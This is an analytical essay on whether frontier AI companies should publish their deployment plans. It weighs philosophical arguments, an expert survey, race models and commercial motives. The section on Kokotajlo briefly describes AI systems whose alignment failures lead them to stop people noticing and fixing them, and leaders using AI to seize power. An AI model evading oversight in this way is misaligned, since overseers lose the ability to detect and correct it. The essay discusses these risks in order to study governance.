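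Outsiders can use the final item to test the rest. Suppose a company says it is building AGI because it fears a less careful rival will otherwise get there first. Evidence that the rival has fallen far behind, or has become much more careful, should then change what the company does. If the company can't name any such evidence, outsiders can reasonably wonder whether the rival is its real reason.

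In 2023, OpenAI wrote that the upside of AGI was so great that it didn't believe stopping development forever was possible or desirable. This is a reason to build AGI at some point, but most of the upside would still be there after a delay. To justify building it now, OpenAI would need a reason that depends on present circumstances, and it could then describe how those circumstances might change. Anthropic's February 2026 policy is more specific. Under it, the company would continue development if it saw a competitor release a comparable model, and readers can work out part of the stopping condition from this.

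Saunders wants any company in a race to write down the conditions under which it would leave, and to have a plan for acting on them. For example, its lead might be large enough that it no longer needs to hurry, or it might find that it or its rivals have changed, so that its victory would no longer be so much better for the world. He doesn't expect a laboratory to stop work when it leaves the race, because it could move people from making models more capable to making models of a fixed capability more reliable. He also thinks a company should keep checking how close the race is, because otherwise it might keep racing when no rival is near.

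Some supporters of a public statement want it to include numbers, such as how likely the company's leaders think it is that one of its own systems will kill more than a billion people in the next five years. They would accept an optimistic estimate, because outsiders could then see exactly where they disagree with the company. Others want companies to separate their altruistic reasons from their leaders' fear of personally missing out on what AGI could provide.

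A company could publish all of this in a page or two. The document would cover the deployment plan's goals and stopping conditions but leave out release dates, internal uses and who gets access.

### Decisions that reshape a society

The next argument would apply even if AI were perfectly safe:

1. People who make a decision that reshapes the terms on which others live together owe those others a justification that they could reasonably accept.
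2. Frontier developers make decisions of this kind, for example about whether to build AI that far exceeds human intelligence.
3. Nobody can assess the justification for a decision without knowing about the decision.
4. So frontier developers should publish these decisions and their reasons for them.

Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains it, an action that affects other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity. Kant imagined a large state that wants to absorb a smaller one because it divides the large state's territory. If the large state announced this principle, small states would unite against it or other powers would compete for the smaller state. The large state can succeed only by keeping the principle secret, which Kant takes as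 a sign that the principle is unjust.

Suppose a developer plans to keep its best system for internal use until nobody can catch up. The AI Futures Project predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will want secrecy because they will fear a public backlash and expect competitors to race harder, and they may worry that their opponents will get the project shut down. If announcing the plan would provoke enough opposition or competition to defeat it, the plan fails Kant's test.

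A plan can fail the test without being unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a state planning a surprise operation against a local mafia. Every mafioso would hide if the police announced the date, but that doesn't make the operation unjust. The police could still announce the general principle that they sometimes carry out surprise raids. Whether a principle passes therefore depends on how specifically someone states it, and Kant didn't explain how specific it should be.

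The philosopher David Luban has suggested refining the test so that the need for secrecy is a sign of injustice only if opposition to the plan would rest at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. A rival that speeds up because it wants the market has no moral objection to the developer's plan, so the need to hide the plan from that rival is little evidence of injustice. Citizens who would try to stop the plan because they don't want one company to dominate them do have a moral objection. Keeping the plan secret to avoid their opposition therefore suggests injustice in a way that police secrecy doesn't.

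Kant's test is whether a principle could withstand publicity before an ideal, rational public, so it doesn't require anyone to publish anything. Luban adds that officials are more likely to adopt policies that could survive publicity if they expect those policies to be made public. *Making the Ideal Real* goes further and finds in Kant a moral duty not to keep one's maxims secret. But maxims are principles of action, and a company could publish all of its principles without publishing its deployment schedule.

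The political philosopher John Rawls held that people who justify the use of political power should appeal only to reasons they can reasonably expect all citizens, as free and equal, to endorse. One defence is that people have a strong interest in understanding and endorsing the justification for the constraints they live under. Critics doubt that this interest is strong enough to rule out sound but controversial reasons. If Rawls was right, a developer couldn't justify transforming society by appealing to, say, a belief that humanity's destiny is to merge with machines. It would need reasons that people without that belief could share.

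Rawls also wanted principles of justice to work as public rules. People should be able to find out what the rules require of them and check, at least in aggregate, whether others comply. He wasn't writing about corporate policies, but this is a sensible standard for a stopping condition. OpenAI's undefined "willingness to slow down" does not meet it.

Developers can answer that Kant and Rawls were writing about politics, and that an AI company is a private business that can't tax or imprison anyone. Private firms don't normally owe the public their strategy. A supermarket chain can transform a town's high street without publishing its expansion plan, and the companies that developed the smartphone changed how billions of people live without first justifying themselves to the public.

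A developer may owe the public its plans even though it is a private company. John Stuart Mill made a similar argument about voters in 1861. He said citizens should generally vote openly, because a vote affects other people and the voter has a duty to use it in the public interest. Although voters are private individuals, he thought their power over others made them accountable, even to people who couldn't vote, such as women at the time, who would also live with the result. The usual argument for a secret ballot is that landlords and employers could otherwise coerce people who depend on them. That is a good reason to protect a tenant's privacy, but a much weaker reason to protect the privacy of a company that could end up with more power than almost anyone else.

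The comparison with smartphones has some force, because much social change comes from commercial decisions that nobody had to justify in advance. But people adopted smartphones one purchase at a time, and each buyer could see roughly what the product did. A developer that automates its own research could produce a system far beyond human intelligence before any customer has chosen to buy it.

OpenAI would also find it hard to use the objection, because it has called for society to set the limits on superintelligence and for informed democratic choices about recursive self-improvement. People can't make an informed choice about a programme if they don't know its outline.

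Under this argument, a company would have to publish its goals, its most important decisions and the rules for making them, including the beneficial parts as well as the risks. But it could keep its prices, ordinary product features and internal discussions private. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites research on central banks by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, which found that publicity made expert advisers with career concerns less likely to voice dissent. A safety team may likewise argue more honestly in private, and the company can publish the decision and its reasons afterwards.

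### Living in an experiment

Philosophers of technology, including Ibo van de Poel, have treated the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. Applied to AI, the idea gives a third argument:

1. When a developer puts a powerful new AI system to use, it runs an experiment on society, because it will discover some important effects only by seeing what happens.
2. The people in an experiment should be able to learn about it and object while their objections could still make a difference.
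3. So developers should tell the public about such uses before they begin.

The AI Futures Project supports the first premise with a comparison to rockets. SpaceX had detailed simulations, well-understood laws of physics and decades of measurements, yet its Starship rockets still blew up in test launches. Its engineers then found out what was wrong with their simulations and tried again. AI developers have no comparable theory for predicting what goals a model will acquire during training, and no reliable way to measure those goals afterwards. OpenAI's caveat about Astra's test results is consistent with this.

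Almost every new product is an experiment in this loose sense, even a new flavour of crisps, so the duty to give notice has to depend on how much harm the experiment could do and whether anyone could undo it. Companies would then owe the public little or no notice of most new products, but a developer would owe a lot before publishing a model's weights.

A more serious difficulty is that publishing a plan informs people without getting their consent, which the ethics of experiments may require. A patient who reads about a medical trial can decline to take part, but nobody can decline to live in a world with advanced AI. The company might even make things worse by treating the public's silence as agreement.

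The objection is right about consent. If an experiment on this scale needs the agreement of everyone in it, developers may not run it at all, however much they publish. But people can use notice for other things. Someone who learns about plans for a dam upstream has no personal veto, but she has time to hire an engineer to check the design, join her neighbours in a lawsuit, support a candidate who opposes the dam, or move before the water arrives.

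People affected by AI have similar options if they hear early enough. A hospital can repair its systems, a union can negotiate before an employer automates its members' work, and a legislature can hold hearings. These steps take weeks or months, but OpenAI allowed two days between *Path to Astra* and the start of the rollout.

Of the four arguments, this one best supports publishing dates. It also supports disclosing who will have access, what the developer will measure and which results would end the experiment. It applies to internal deployment only where the effects could reach outsiders, as they did at Hugging Face, and it doesn't require a company to explain what it would do with its profits.

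### Power that nobody can check

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is most worried about the people who would know the secret. His ethical argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a developer trains AGI in secret, a few dozen people will judge whether it is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials will decide what to do with it.
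2. That small group could use AGI to gain power that nobody else could resist.
3. Other people can't check this power if they don't know about it.
4. Nobody should put a small group in that position when there is a workable alternative.
5. So developers should not train AGI in secret.

Kokotajlo used to think that the best protection was for good people to build AGI first, but he now expects events to be so chaotic that even good people would be tempted to abuse their power. For example, the leaders of a project might fear that if they shared power, they would be tried for their earlier reckless decisions. They could ask their AI systems how to avoid that. In the worst case, they could train the systems to help them take over the United States government and later the world.

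Kokotajlo also believes that wider scrutiny would make AGI safer and that rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not a developer is open. But someone could doubt both claims and still object to the concentration of power. He concedes that openness would let some bad actors learn things sooner, though he thinks leaders have an incentive to exaggerate this risk. He isn't confident in the overall argument, and he is even less confident in any particular policy. He first asks chief executives to state publicly that training AGI in secret would be unsafe and unethical, and to promise not to do it. He would back the promise with public reporting requirements.

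A company's own staff might provide a check, but Saunders' account of OpenAI suggests this check can be weak. He was disturbed that the first draft of the company's Preparedness Framework didn't say whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be at the Critical level of risk. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether people couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release High-risk or Critical-risk systems unless OpenAI could reduce the risk, and the company agreed. But the chief executive remained the main judge of whether a system was safe enough to deploy, and the safety group advising on the decision could be overruled.

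The employees who objected also had reason to worry about speaking publicly. Saunders describes agreements under which departing staff could lose vested shares, worth millions of dollars in some cases, if they criticised OpenAI. The company could have fired a dissenting member of the safety group and then pressed that person to sign such an agreement. OpenAI took steps to undo the agreements only after they became public and people inside and outside the company objected. Saunders is only one former employee, and he had lost trust in the leadership. Even so, outsiders couldn't have relied on staff to warn them while the agreements were in force.

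Someone who trusts the small group might defend secrecy with an argument from Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian. Sidgwick thought it could be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly, if secrecy prevented bad consequences. He also thought this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret. A developer might similarly conclude that if it published its plans, the public would panic, a worse company would win, and everyone would be worse off. It would have to be right about all of those consequences and about its own motives. Saunders doubts that people who have spent years building something can think critically about its dangers, and if they keep it secret, hardly anyone else can correct them.

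Elected governments offer a better answer to Kokotajlo. Citizens elect people who attend intelligence briefings, and they accept that governments keep some secrets on their behalf. In *State Secrecy and Democracy*, Mokrosinska gives a qualified defence of this arrangement, arguing that executive and legislative secrecy can be a legitimate exercise of democratic authority. A developer could therefore give its full plan to the government in confidence. Someone outside the company would then know about the company's power, and rivals and hostile states would be less likely to learn the details.

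Kokotajlo doesn't think telling the White House would be much protection, because a developer with the worst intentions would also want to do it. A president who knew nothing might listen to a whistleblower and shut the project down, but one who had already joined it in the name of national security would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor. He would also lack the expertise to judge whether the system was safe, and he would hesitate to consult many outside experts because each of them might leak. Kokotajlo cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Its leaders hid it from Congress partly because they feared losing their funding, and Stalin ended up knowing more about it than Congress did.

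These are predictions about how a president would behave, and a different arrangement could avoid some of the problems. A developer could inform both the executive and a legislative committee that has its own technical staff. Saunders thinks the bar for withholding information from the legislature should be extremely high. If lawmakers publicly set the rules for what companies may withhold and then monitored the companies in private, the remaining secrecy would have some democratic authority. Mokrosinska's defence covers power that belongs to the state, and a company that decides by itself what to conceal can't claim the same authority.

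Confidential reporting to a government would still have limits. One country's government doesn't represent people elsewhere, who would also be affected. The government might also want the power for itself, in which case telling only the government would add only a few people to the small group. And officials can't easily represent public opinion on a question the public has never had a chance to debate. Saunders suggests that a developer could ask people about several hypothetical situations in advance, without revealing which it expected to face.

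This argument most strongly supports disclosing the parts of a plan that companies have published least about: internal uses, who can overrule the decision-makers, and what the company would do with a decisive lead. The public could learn from a list of dangerous capabilities that the power exists, but not who controls it. The argument doesn't require a company to publish technical methods or an ordinary product schedule.

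Timing also matters, because publication can check a developer's power only while other people can still respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that, on Kant's reasoning, the stronger a despot is, the more principles he can announce without defeating his own purpose. Likewise, a developer with an unassailable lead could publish its entire plan, because nobody could stop it.

### What experts thought in 2023

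*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a GovAI survey of experts from AGI laboratories, universities and civil society about some of these duties. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023. They rated up to 50 statements about what laboratories should do, 20 of which were optional.

The table gives the results for the five statements about publication, then for four about telling particular parties in advance. "Agreed" combines people who somewhat or strongly agreed.

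| What laboratories should do | Agreed | Disagreed | Number who answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publish their strategies for making systems safe and aligned | 89.7% | 0% | 39 |
| Publish results of external scrutiny | 89.5% | 2.6% | 38 |
| Make public statements about how they make high-stakes decisions | 86.8% | 5.3% | 38 |
| Publish results of internal risk assessments | 86.5% | 2.7% | 37 |
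| Publish their views on AGI's risks and benefits, including how much risk they will take | 86.3% | 2.0% | 51 |
| Register large training runs with a state body | 78.4% | 9.8% | 51 |
| Notify a state body before deploying powerful models | 72.5% | 9.8% | 51 |
| Notify people whom a model will negatively affect before deploying it | 55.6% | 5.6% | 36 |
| Notify other laboratories before deploying powerful models | 42.1% | 13.2% | 38 |

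*New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, included no statement on whether laboratories should publish deployment plans. The closest proposal respondents supported was that laboratories explain how they make high-stakes decisions and how much risk they will accept, which would cover part of a plan. Under the wording respondents endorsed, laboratories could withhold the results of risk assessments and external scrutiny if publication would "unduly reveal proprietary information or itself produce significant risk". But they would have to publish a justification for accepting whatever risk remained, which is close to the duty to give reasons.

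The high levels of agreement on publication were typical of the survey, which averaged 85.2 percent agreement across all 50 statements. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' abstract wording made them easier to agree with. Someone who agrees that laboratories should publish an alignment strategy may have in mind anything from a blog post to a detailed technical programme.

The sample was small, and the researchers selected people for their relevant expertise. They acknowledge that they probably favoured experts they already knew, that the people who replied may have differed from those who didn't, and that the list leaned heavily towards specialists in AGI safety and governance. Twenty-five respondents worked at AGI laboratories. The results can't show what the public thinks, and because the researchers didn't ask for reasons, they can't show which moral argument, if any, persuaded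 the people who agreed.

Respondents were less supportive of warning someone before a deployment than of publishing documents. Only 55.6 percent agreed that laboratories should notify the people a model would harm, although few disagreed and 22.2 percent said they didn't know. Respondents may have doubted that a laboratory could identify those people in advance. Publishing a plan would avoid that problem, since the laboratory wouldn't need to know whom to contact.

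## Would publishing plans make AI development safer?

Even a company that owed the public nothing might have good reason to publish its plans, if doing so made a disaster less likely. Supporters expect that publishing would make the company think harder about its plans and let outsiders catch what it missed. The main worry is that rivals would also read the plans and speed up their own work.

### Getting the plan onto paper

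A company could get some of the benefit without publishing anything, since Yudkowsky and Soares' point about putting crucial assumptions in one place applies just as well to an unpublished plan. But a company that has to publish a plan must first agree on one. In *A challenge for AGI organizations*, Soares guesses that people at Anthropic and DeepMind had various plans, or pieces of plans, and that neither organisation had settled on one. He thinks a company in that position should pick a plan and document its main strategic disagreements now rather than later.

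A lab's head of safety might assume that the company will pause for six months once its models can do research unaided, while its head of products assumes two weeks. They could go years without noticing the disagreement, until someone had to write down how long the pause would last.

In *What's the short timeline plan*, Hobbhahn imagined advising a company that expected to build AGI by 2027 and would accept a delay of no more than three months. He wanted the company to keep its models' written reasoning readable to people, even if this made ordinary uses cost twice as much and high-stakes uses five times as much. He acknowledged that a company unwilling to wait more than three months might not accept those costs either.

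Once the plan was public, other people could help improve it, and they didn't need secret information to notice its gaps. Hobbhahn had openly assumed that governments would make no major changes, so, as one reader pointed out, the plan left out much of the work that might get the United States government to act, such as explaining the risks of misaligned AI to senior policymakers. The reader also wanted a plan for what the trailing laboratories should do if one company gained an insurmountable lead.

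Yudkowsky and Soares also hoped that companies would compete to have "the most sane and reasonable plan". This would work only if the people a company wants to impress, such as recruits, customers and regulators, can recognise a good plan and care about it. Experience with safety frameworks is mixed. Other companies adopted them after Anthropic published the first, but when Anthropic withdrew its pledge to wait, GovAI worried that others would weaken theirs too. Companies may also compete on capability instead of safety. Microsoft, for example, was comparing capability when it scored its own model on OpenAI's perplexity test.

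Governments could benefit even if the company learned nothing. Bostrom expects openness about capabilities, and about when new ones are likely to arrive, to help societies prepare and to direct more money to safety in the situations that most need it. For example, if a government learned in March that a company expected to have a powerful hacking model by December, it would have nine months to help electricity suppliers repair their systems, instead of first hearing about the model from a system card on release day.

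*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on games in which players act out a race to build advanced AI. It argues that people who have only public information are likely to misjudge the state of AI development, and it suggests mandatory transparency, even if only government officials receive the information. Bostrom thinks openness about capabilities might also make nationalisation more likely, because officials could see when and where to intervene. Whether nationalisation would be safer depends on who would otherwise control the technology.

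### Why outsiders might help safety most

Outsiders who can see more of a company's work can help make its systems safer, but also more powerful. Bostrom tentatively suggests that safety would gain more than capability, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about what it can do.

A company soon finds out if it has overestimated its model's programming ability, because the code doesn't run, but it may get no sign that it has overestimated the model's safety until an accident months later. Optimism about safety can therefore last longer, which leaves more for people who don't share it to correct. Bostrom compares this to the argument over experiments that make flu viruses more transmissible, in which flu researchers were most directly involved and epidemiologists were outsiders from a nearby field.

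Bostrom also thinks outsiders may have better motives. Everyone benefits from safety, whereas the company gets much of the profit from a more powerful model, so outside researchers may spend a larger share of their effort on safety. The opposite could be true for an unusually altruistic company, because less conscientious outsiders would dilute its focus on safety. But he warns that most groups will regard themselves as unusually altruistic whether or not they are.

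Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has another reason for wanting more people to scrutinize AI development. Developers can usually find and repair ordinary alignment failures, he argues, but some failures lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Once systems are more capable than people and have wide access and responsibility, a single failure of this second kind could be catastrophic. He predicts that a secret AGI project would most likely produce a misaligned system that the few people in charge believe is aligned.

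He proposes that companies publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite public comment on it. Employees could criticise it online without permission. Once a company's internal models reached a specified score on agreed tests, it would also publish their best results on all capabilities of interest. He thinks these measures, together with access for at least ten thousand outside researchers, would bring "10x-1000x more brainpower" to analysing safety cases, looking for misalignment and doing alignment research.

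That figure is a guess, and Kokotajlo doesn't show a calculation. By rough arithmetic, it looks possible but depends heavily on how much time people give. If 30 people inside a company work on the problem, 10,000 outsiders would be about 330 times as many. But if each insider works 160 hours a month and each outsider gives four, the outsiders would contribute only about eight times as many hours. Outsiders might also duplicate one another's work, or see something that all 30 insiders missed.

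Much of this extra effort depends on access to the models. Someone who has only a published plan can notice that it relies on a monitor catching every dangerous action, and ask what happens if the monitor fails. But to find out how often the monitor fails, she needs the monitor, the model or the company's test results.

### How disclosure could use up a lead

Bostrom worries about openness mainly because a developer may need time at the end for safety work that can't be done until the rest of the system exists. He imagines a case where designing, installing and testing the controls takes another six months after the AI is otherwise fully functional.

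Whether the developer can take those six months and keep its lead depends on how far behind its rivals are. Suppose, for illustration, that the nearest rival is eight months behind. The developer can then finish the controls and still be two months ahead. But if disclosure has cut its lead to four months, a rival that skips the controls will have an equally capable system running two months before the developer is ready. The developer then has to choose between rushing the controls and letting a less careful company take the lead. The more companies there are close behind, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the controls.

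A company with a small lead would also struggle to use any safety measure that makes its system less effective. Bostrom gives the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with plenty of time could use the safe AI while looking for something faster.

It isn't obvious that publishing a deployment plan would shorten a company's lead by four months, or even one. Bostrom was mostly concerned about companies sharing algorithms and source code, which a plan would leave out. But one reader of Kokotajlo's essay argued that the disclosures he wants would speed up rivals considerably by pointing them towards the right research and helping them raise very large investments. The reader also mentioned distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Rivals would need the better model's outputs for that, so distillation is a much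 stronger objection to giving thousands of outsiders access than to publishing a plan.

Even if a published plan revealed nothing technical, rivals could speed up because it showed them they were behind. News about competitors can affect whether a company stops. Under Anthropic's February 2026 policy, for example, holding back a dangerous model depends partly on what competitors have released.

Secrecy can also lead developers to rush, because a developer that is eight months ahead may believe it is two weeks ahead and skip six months of safety work that it had time to do. Whether publication makes the race more dangerous therefore depends partly on what companies would otherwise believe about one another.

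### A race in which ignorance is safer

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to study how information affects a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The model has five quantities:

- *n*, the number of teams
- *c*, a team's capability, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ
- µ, the highest possible capability, which is larger when skill matters more than risk-taking
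- *s*, a team's safety precautions, from 0 for none to 1 for total safety
- *e*, the enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins and builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

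Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams with µ = 1 and *e* = 1, where neither knows its own or the other's capability and both begin with precautions of 0.9. If one team cuts its precautions by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth 0.9 to it and a loss is worth nothing, so it gains about 0.009. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by about 0.005. The cut is worth making for either team, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the two effects cancel out. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, although both teams would have been better off at 0.9.

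The answer changes when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take bigger risks to compensate. If every team knows every other team's capability, the winner's precautions depend on its lead over the second-place team. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses precautions of 0.3. The runner-up could catch up only by abandoning all precautions, which would guarantee a disaster if it won, so it gains nothing by trying. But the leader's system still has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

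The table gives the chance of disaster that the formulas imply for two teams in two different races.

| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill matters more, maximum enmity (µ = 2, *e* = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Risk-taking matters more, moderate enmity (µ = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The order of the percentages matters, but they aren't forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure µ or *e* for real companies. Complete ignorance is never the most dangerous condition in this model, and Armstrong and colleagues call this result a curse of too much information. Bostrom later used the result to warn that openness about capabilities could make a race worse even if it revealed nothing that helped anyone build AI.

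But companies would usually know something about their own capability before a plan was published, because they now have years of test results on their own models. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were effectively ignorant of their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. The more relevant comparison now is between the table's last two columns, where publication raises the risk in the first race and lowers it in the second.

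Publication might also change how companies feel about one another. Bostrom thinks openness about goals and governance could build trust, particularly if competitors expect to share in a rival's success. If publication halved the enmity in the first race to 0.5, the chance of disaster would be 23 percent, lower than the 33 percent for two hostile teams that kept their capabilities private. The chance would be 19 percent if the teams became friendlier while remaining secretive, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

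### Races in which openness is safer

The team with the highest score always wins in that model, which is unrealistic. A slightly weaker team might get lucky. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, kept the trade-off between safety and performance but made the outcome uncertain. If one of two competitors leads by *d* after subtracting its precautions, its chance of winning is:

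1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, meaning how much a small lead helps. With a lead of 0.5, a competitor wins 62 percent of the time if *m* is 1, but more than 99 percent of the time if *m* is 10.

In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, learning about a rival can make a competitor either more careful or more reckless. Competitors that find they are far apart compete less, because the result is fairly clear, while those that find they are close cut their precautions drastically. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information.

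Their historical example is the atomic bomb. The United States hurried partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. Someone who overestimates a rival can take risks that weren't needed to win.

It's hard to say how decisive the race to build AGI is. If the first company to automate its research soon becomes impossible to catch, a small lead could decide who wins, and openness about capabilities would be dangerous. If several companies keep reaching similar capabilities within months of one another, a small lead matters less. Emery-Xu and colleagues also modelled two states that want a military technology, whereas companies have customers, investors and regulators to consider.

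Protecting a leader's advantage isn't always safer either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of competition between states, a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in earlier work by Stafford and colleagues, a bigger gap increases the risk when the rivals are very hostile. If a desperate rival is willing to gamble, a company that keeps its eight-month lead through secrecy may not get its six safe months.

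None of these results covers companies that could agree to slow down, watch one another and respond to cheating. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two profit-seeking companies that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate between those two speeds. Once the leading company's capabilities exceed what that knowledge can make safe, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

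Suppose the two companies are level, and their profits would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced or 5 percent if both kept pace with safety. In the simplest version of the model, the companies do better by pacing together only if racing carries at least about a 5 percent risk of disaster each year. For the companies, a smaller risk would be worth taking for the extra profit, even though a disaster might be far worse for everyone else.

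Even when both companies would be better off pacing, each may be tempted to cheat. A company that speeds up can build a bigger lead if its internal capabilities stay hidden until deployment, because its rival takes longer to notice and speed up too. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find that the longer capabilities stay hidden, the harder it is to sustain pacing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its precautions once and can't respond to what the others do, so knowing about rivals can't discourage cheating in this way.

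This is a good argument for quickly publishing what internal models can do, in a form that others can check. It is a weaker argument for publishing intentions, because a company that meant to cheat could publish a plan to pause, and its rivals would still need some way to see whether it had paused.

### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to think openness about AGI would be bad for humanity. He expected it to start an intense race that someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI aggressively to seize power.

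He now thinks much of this race is happening anyway. If rivals are already going about as fast as they can, announcing a milestone won't make them go much faster. He also expects the Chinese government to use spying and hacking to find out what American companies are doing, even if the American public doesn't know. A serious slowdown would need international coordination, so he sees less value in hiding progress in the hope that others won't notice. He had also thought of openness as a choice between total secrecy and giving away the weights and code, but now favours something in between.

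In 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks, which makes his claim about rivals' speed less convincing. Companies that can choose to slow down aren't always working as fast as they can, so bad news about a competitor could make them speed up, though the pauses don't show by how much.

Readers of Kokotajlo's essay disagreed about the same point. The reader who expected disclosure to speed up rivals had in mind mainly other American companies and developers of openly available models, which are unlikely to spy on one another as successfully as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Another reader replied that this is a good reason for a company not to disclose alone, but a poor guide to what would happen if every company had to. This second reader thought the main question in that case was whether American companies would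 spend more on safety if their American rivals were further behind.

The second reader also suspected that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is happening. The public knows less and can dismiss the rumours as hype because it has no credible source. If that's right, rivals would learn fairly little from publication and everyone else would learn a lot, which is the situation where Kokotajlo's proposal works best. The first reader was sympathetic and thought transparency would probably increase spending on safety. But they put the chance that public pressure would reduce that spending at between 2 and 20 percent, because companies might be distracted by public relations, legal problems and arguments about AI's effect on the economy.

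Kokotajlo and both readers were guessing. They could narrow their disagreement by finding out how much companies already know about one another. If a plan surprised journalists but not rival companies, that would support Kokotajlo's view.

### Talking to everyone

Another objection is that publishing to everyone could leave people knowing less. In the discussion of Saunders' principles for the AGI race, one commenter quoted a warning about organisations that try to be accountable to a vague idea of "the public". When somebody misunderstands a statement, such an organisation communicates less, which leads to more misunderstanding and even less communication. Eventually the public relations department controls everything the organisation publishes and has little interest in giving people accurate beliefs.

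This could happen to a deployment plan. Suppose a company writes that it will stop training if a model shows signs of deceiving its evaluators. A newspaper reports that the company expects its AI to lie, and the lawyers remove the sentence from the next version. The company has been punished for being specific, and readers have lost a useful stopping condition.

The warning came with an alternative, in which a company could choose a small group it trusts, such as auditors or a non-profit board, to examine its actions closely, and let the public see how that process works. The group would have time to understand complicated reasons. But if it is too small or too close to the company, it may fail to notice contradictions between what the company believes and what it does, a weakness that Bostrom hoped outsiders would correct.

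Hobbhahn's priorities suggest that a company can share its plan with more than one audience. He would have it first explain the whole plan, including how much risk its leaders will accept, to its own decision-makers, so that employees know if that is far more risk than they would accept themselves. Outside experts would come next and could see everything under confidentiality agreements. He thinks companies also have a moral reason to give the public quite a lot of detail, but he expects them to publish less than he would like because public relations departments tend to avoid risk.

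The misunderstanding spiral is plausible, but the people discussing it did not name an AI company as an example. It also lets any company dismiss criticism by claiming that the public has misunderstood it.

### Has criticism improved a plan?

The example that would most help supporters of publication is a developer that published a plan, heard from outsiders that part of it was unsafe, and changed that part. They haven't produced one, though one may exist, since a company can act on criticism without admitting it. Hobbhahn wrote that safety frameworks let outsiders understand and criticise companies' plans in broad strokes. Some of the criticism was inaccurate or unhelpful. He still expected the overall effect to be "highly net positive", though he didn't identify a change that the criticism had caused.

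None of the nearest cases clearly shows outside criticism leading a company to change a published safety plan. Saunders and his colleagues persuaded OpenAI to add a commitment to its Preparedness Framework, but they were employees criticising a draft. OpenAI backed away from its restrictive exit agreements after they became public, which shows that publicity can change a company's behaviour, but those agreements weren't a safety plan. OpenAI also revised Astra's system card six days after publishing it, but we can't tell from the timing alone whether outside criticism was the reason.

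Direct evidence for the opposing worry is just as hard to find. In the models, a race can become more dangerous or safer when competitors learn about one another, depending on assumptions that nobody has measured. Anthropic's policy shows that a company may take account of what its competitors have released, but not that any company has cut its safety work after reading a rival's plan.

Yudkowsky and Soares asked readers to write down their own criticisms of OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan before seeing what the two thought. This exercise could provide better evidence about outside scrutiny. If many people independently found the same serious flaws, the field would depend less on a few critics. A developer could go further by publishing a draft plan, keeping the comments and recording which ones led to changes. Kokotajlo's proposal for public comment on safety cases would produce much of that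 record.

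## What commercial reasons do developers have for keeping plans private?

Even a developer that expects criticism to improve its plan has to consider how publishing it could hurt the business. The company would bear most of that harm, while everyone would share the safety benefit. OpenAI has publicly cited competition as one reason for withholding information, but outsiders mostly have to infer the others.

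### Imitation by rivals

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power behind it, the training method and how the company built the dataset. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" as well as safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time. OpenAI still gave this reason in 2026, when it reserved the right to leave proprietary information out of its progress reports.

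Even a short lead over rivals can be worth a lot of money. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. If a rival caught up two months sooner, Anthropic would lose a large part of the period in which a new model earns the most.

But everything on OpenAI's 2023 list was technical. A rival that learns OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028 still has to work out how to build one. A plan could, however, help the rival choose which research to pursue. If three approaches to giving models long-term memory seem equally promising, and a developer's plan reserves most of its computing power for one, a rival might drop the other two. That gives developers a good reason to leave research directions out of a published plan, but not to leave out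 who can overrule the chief executive.

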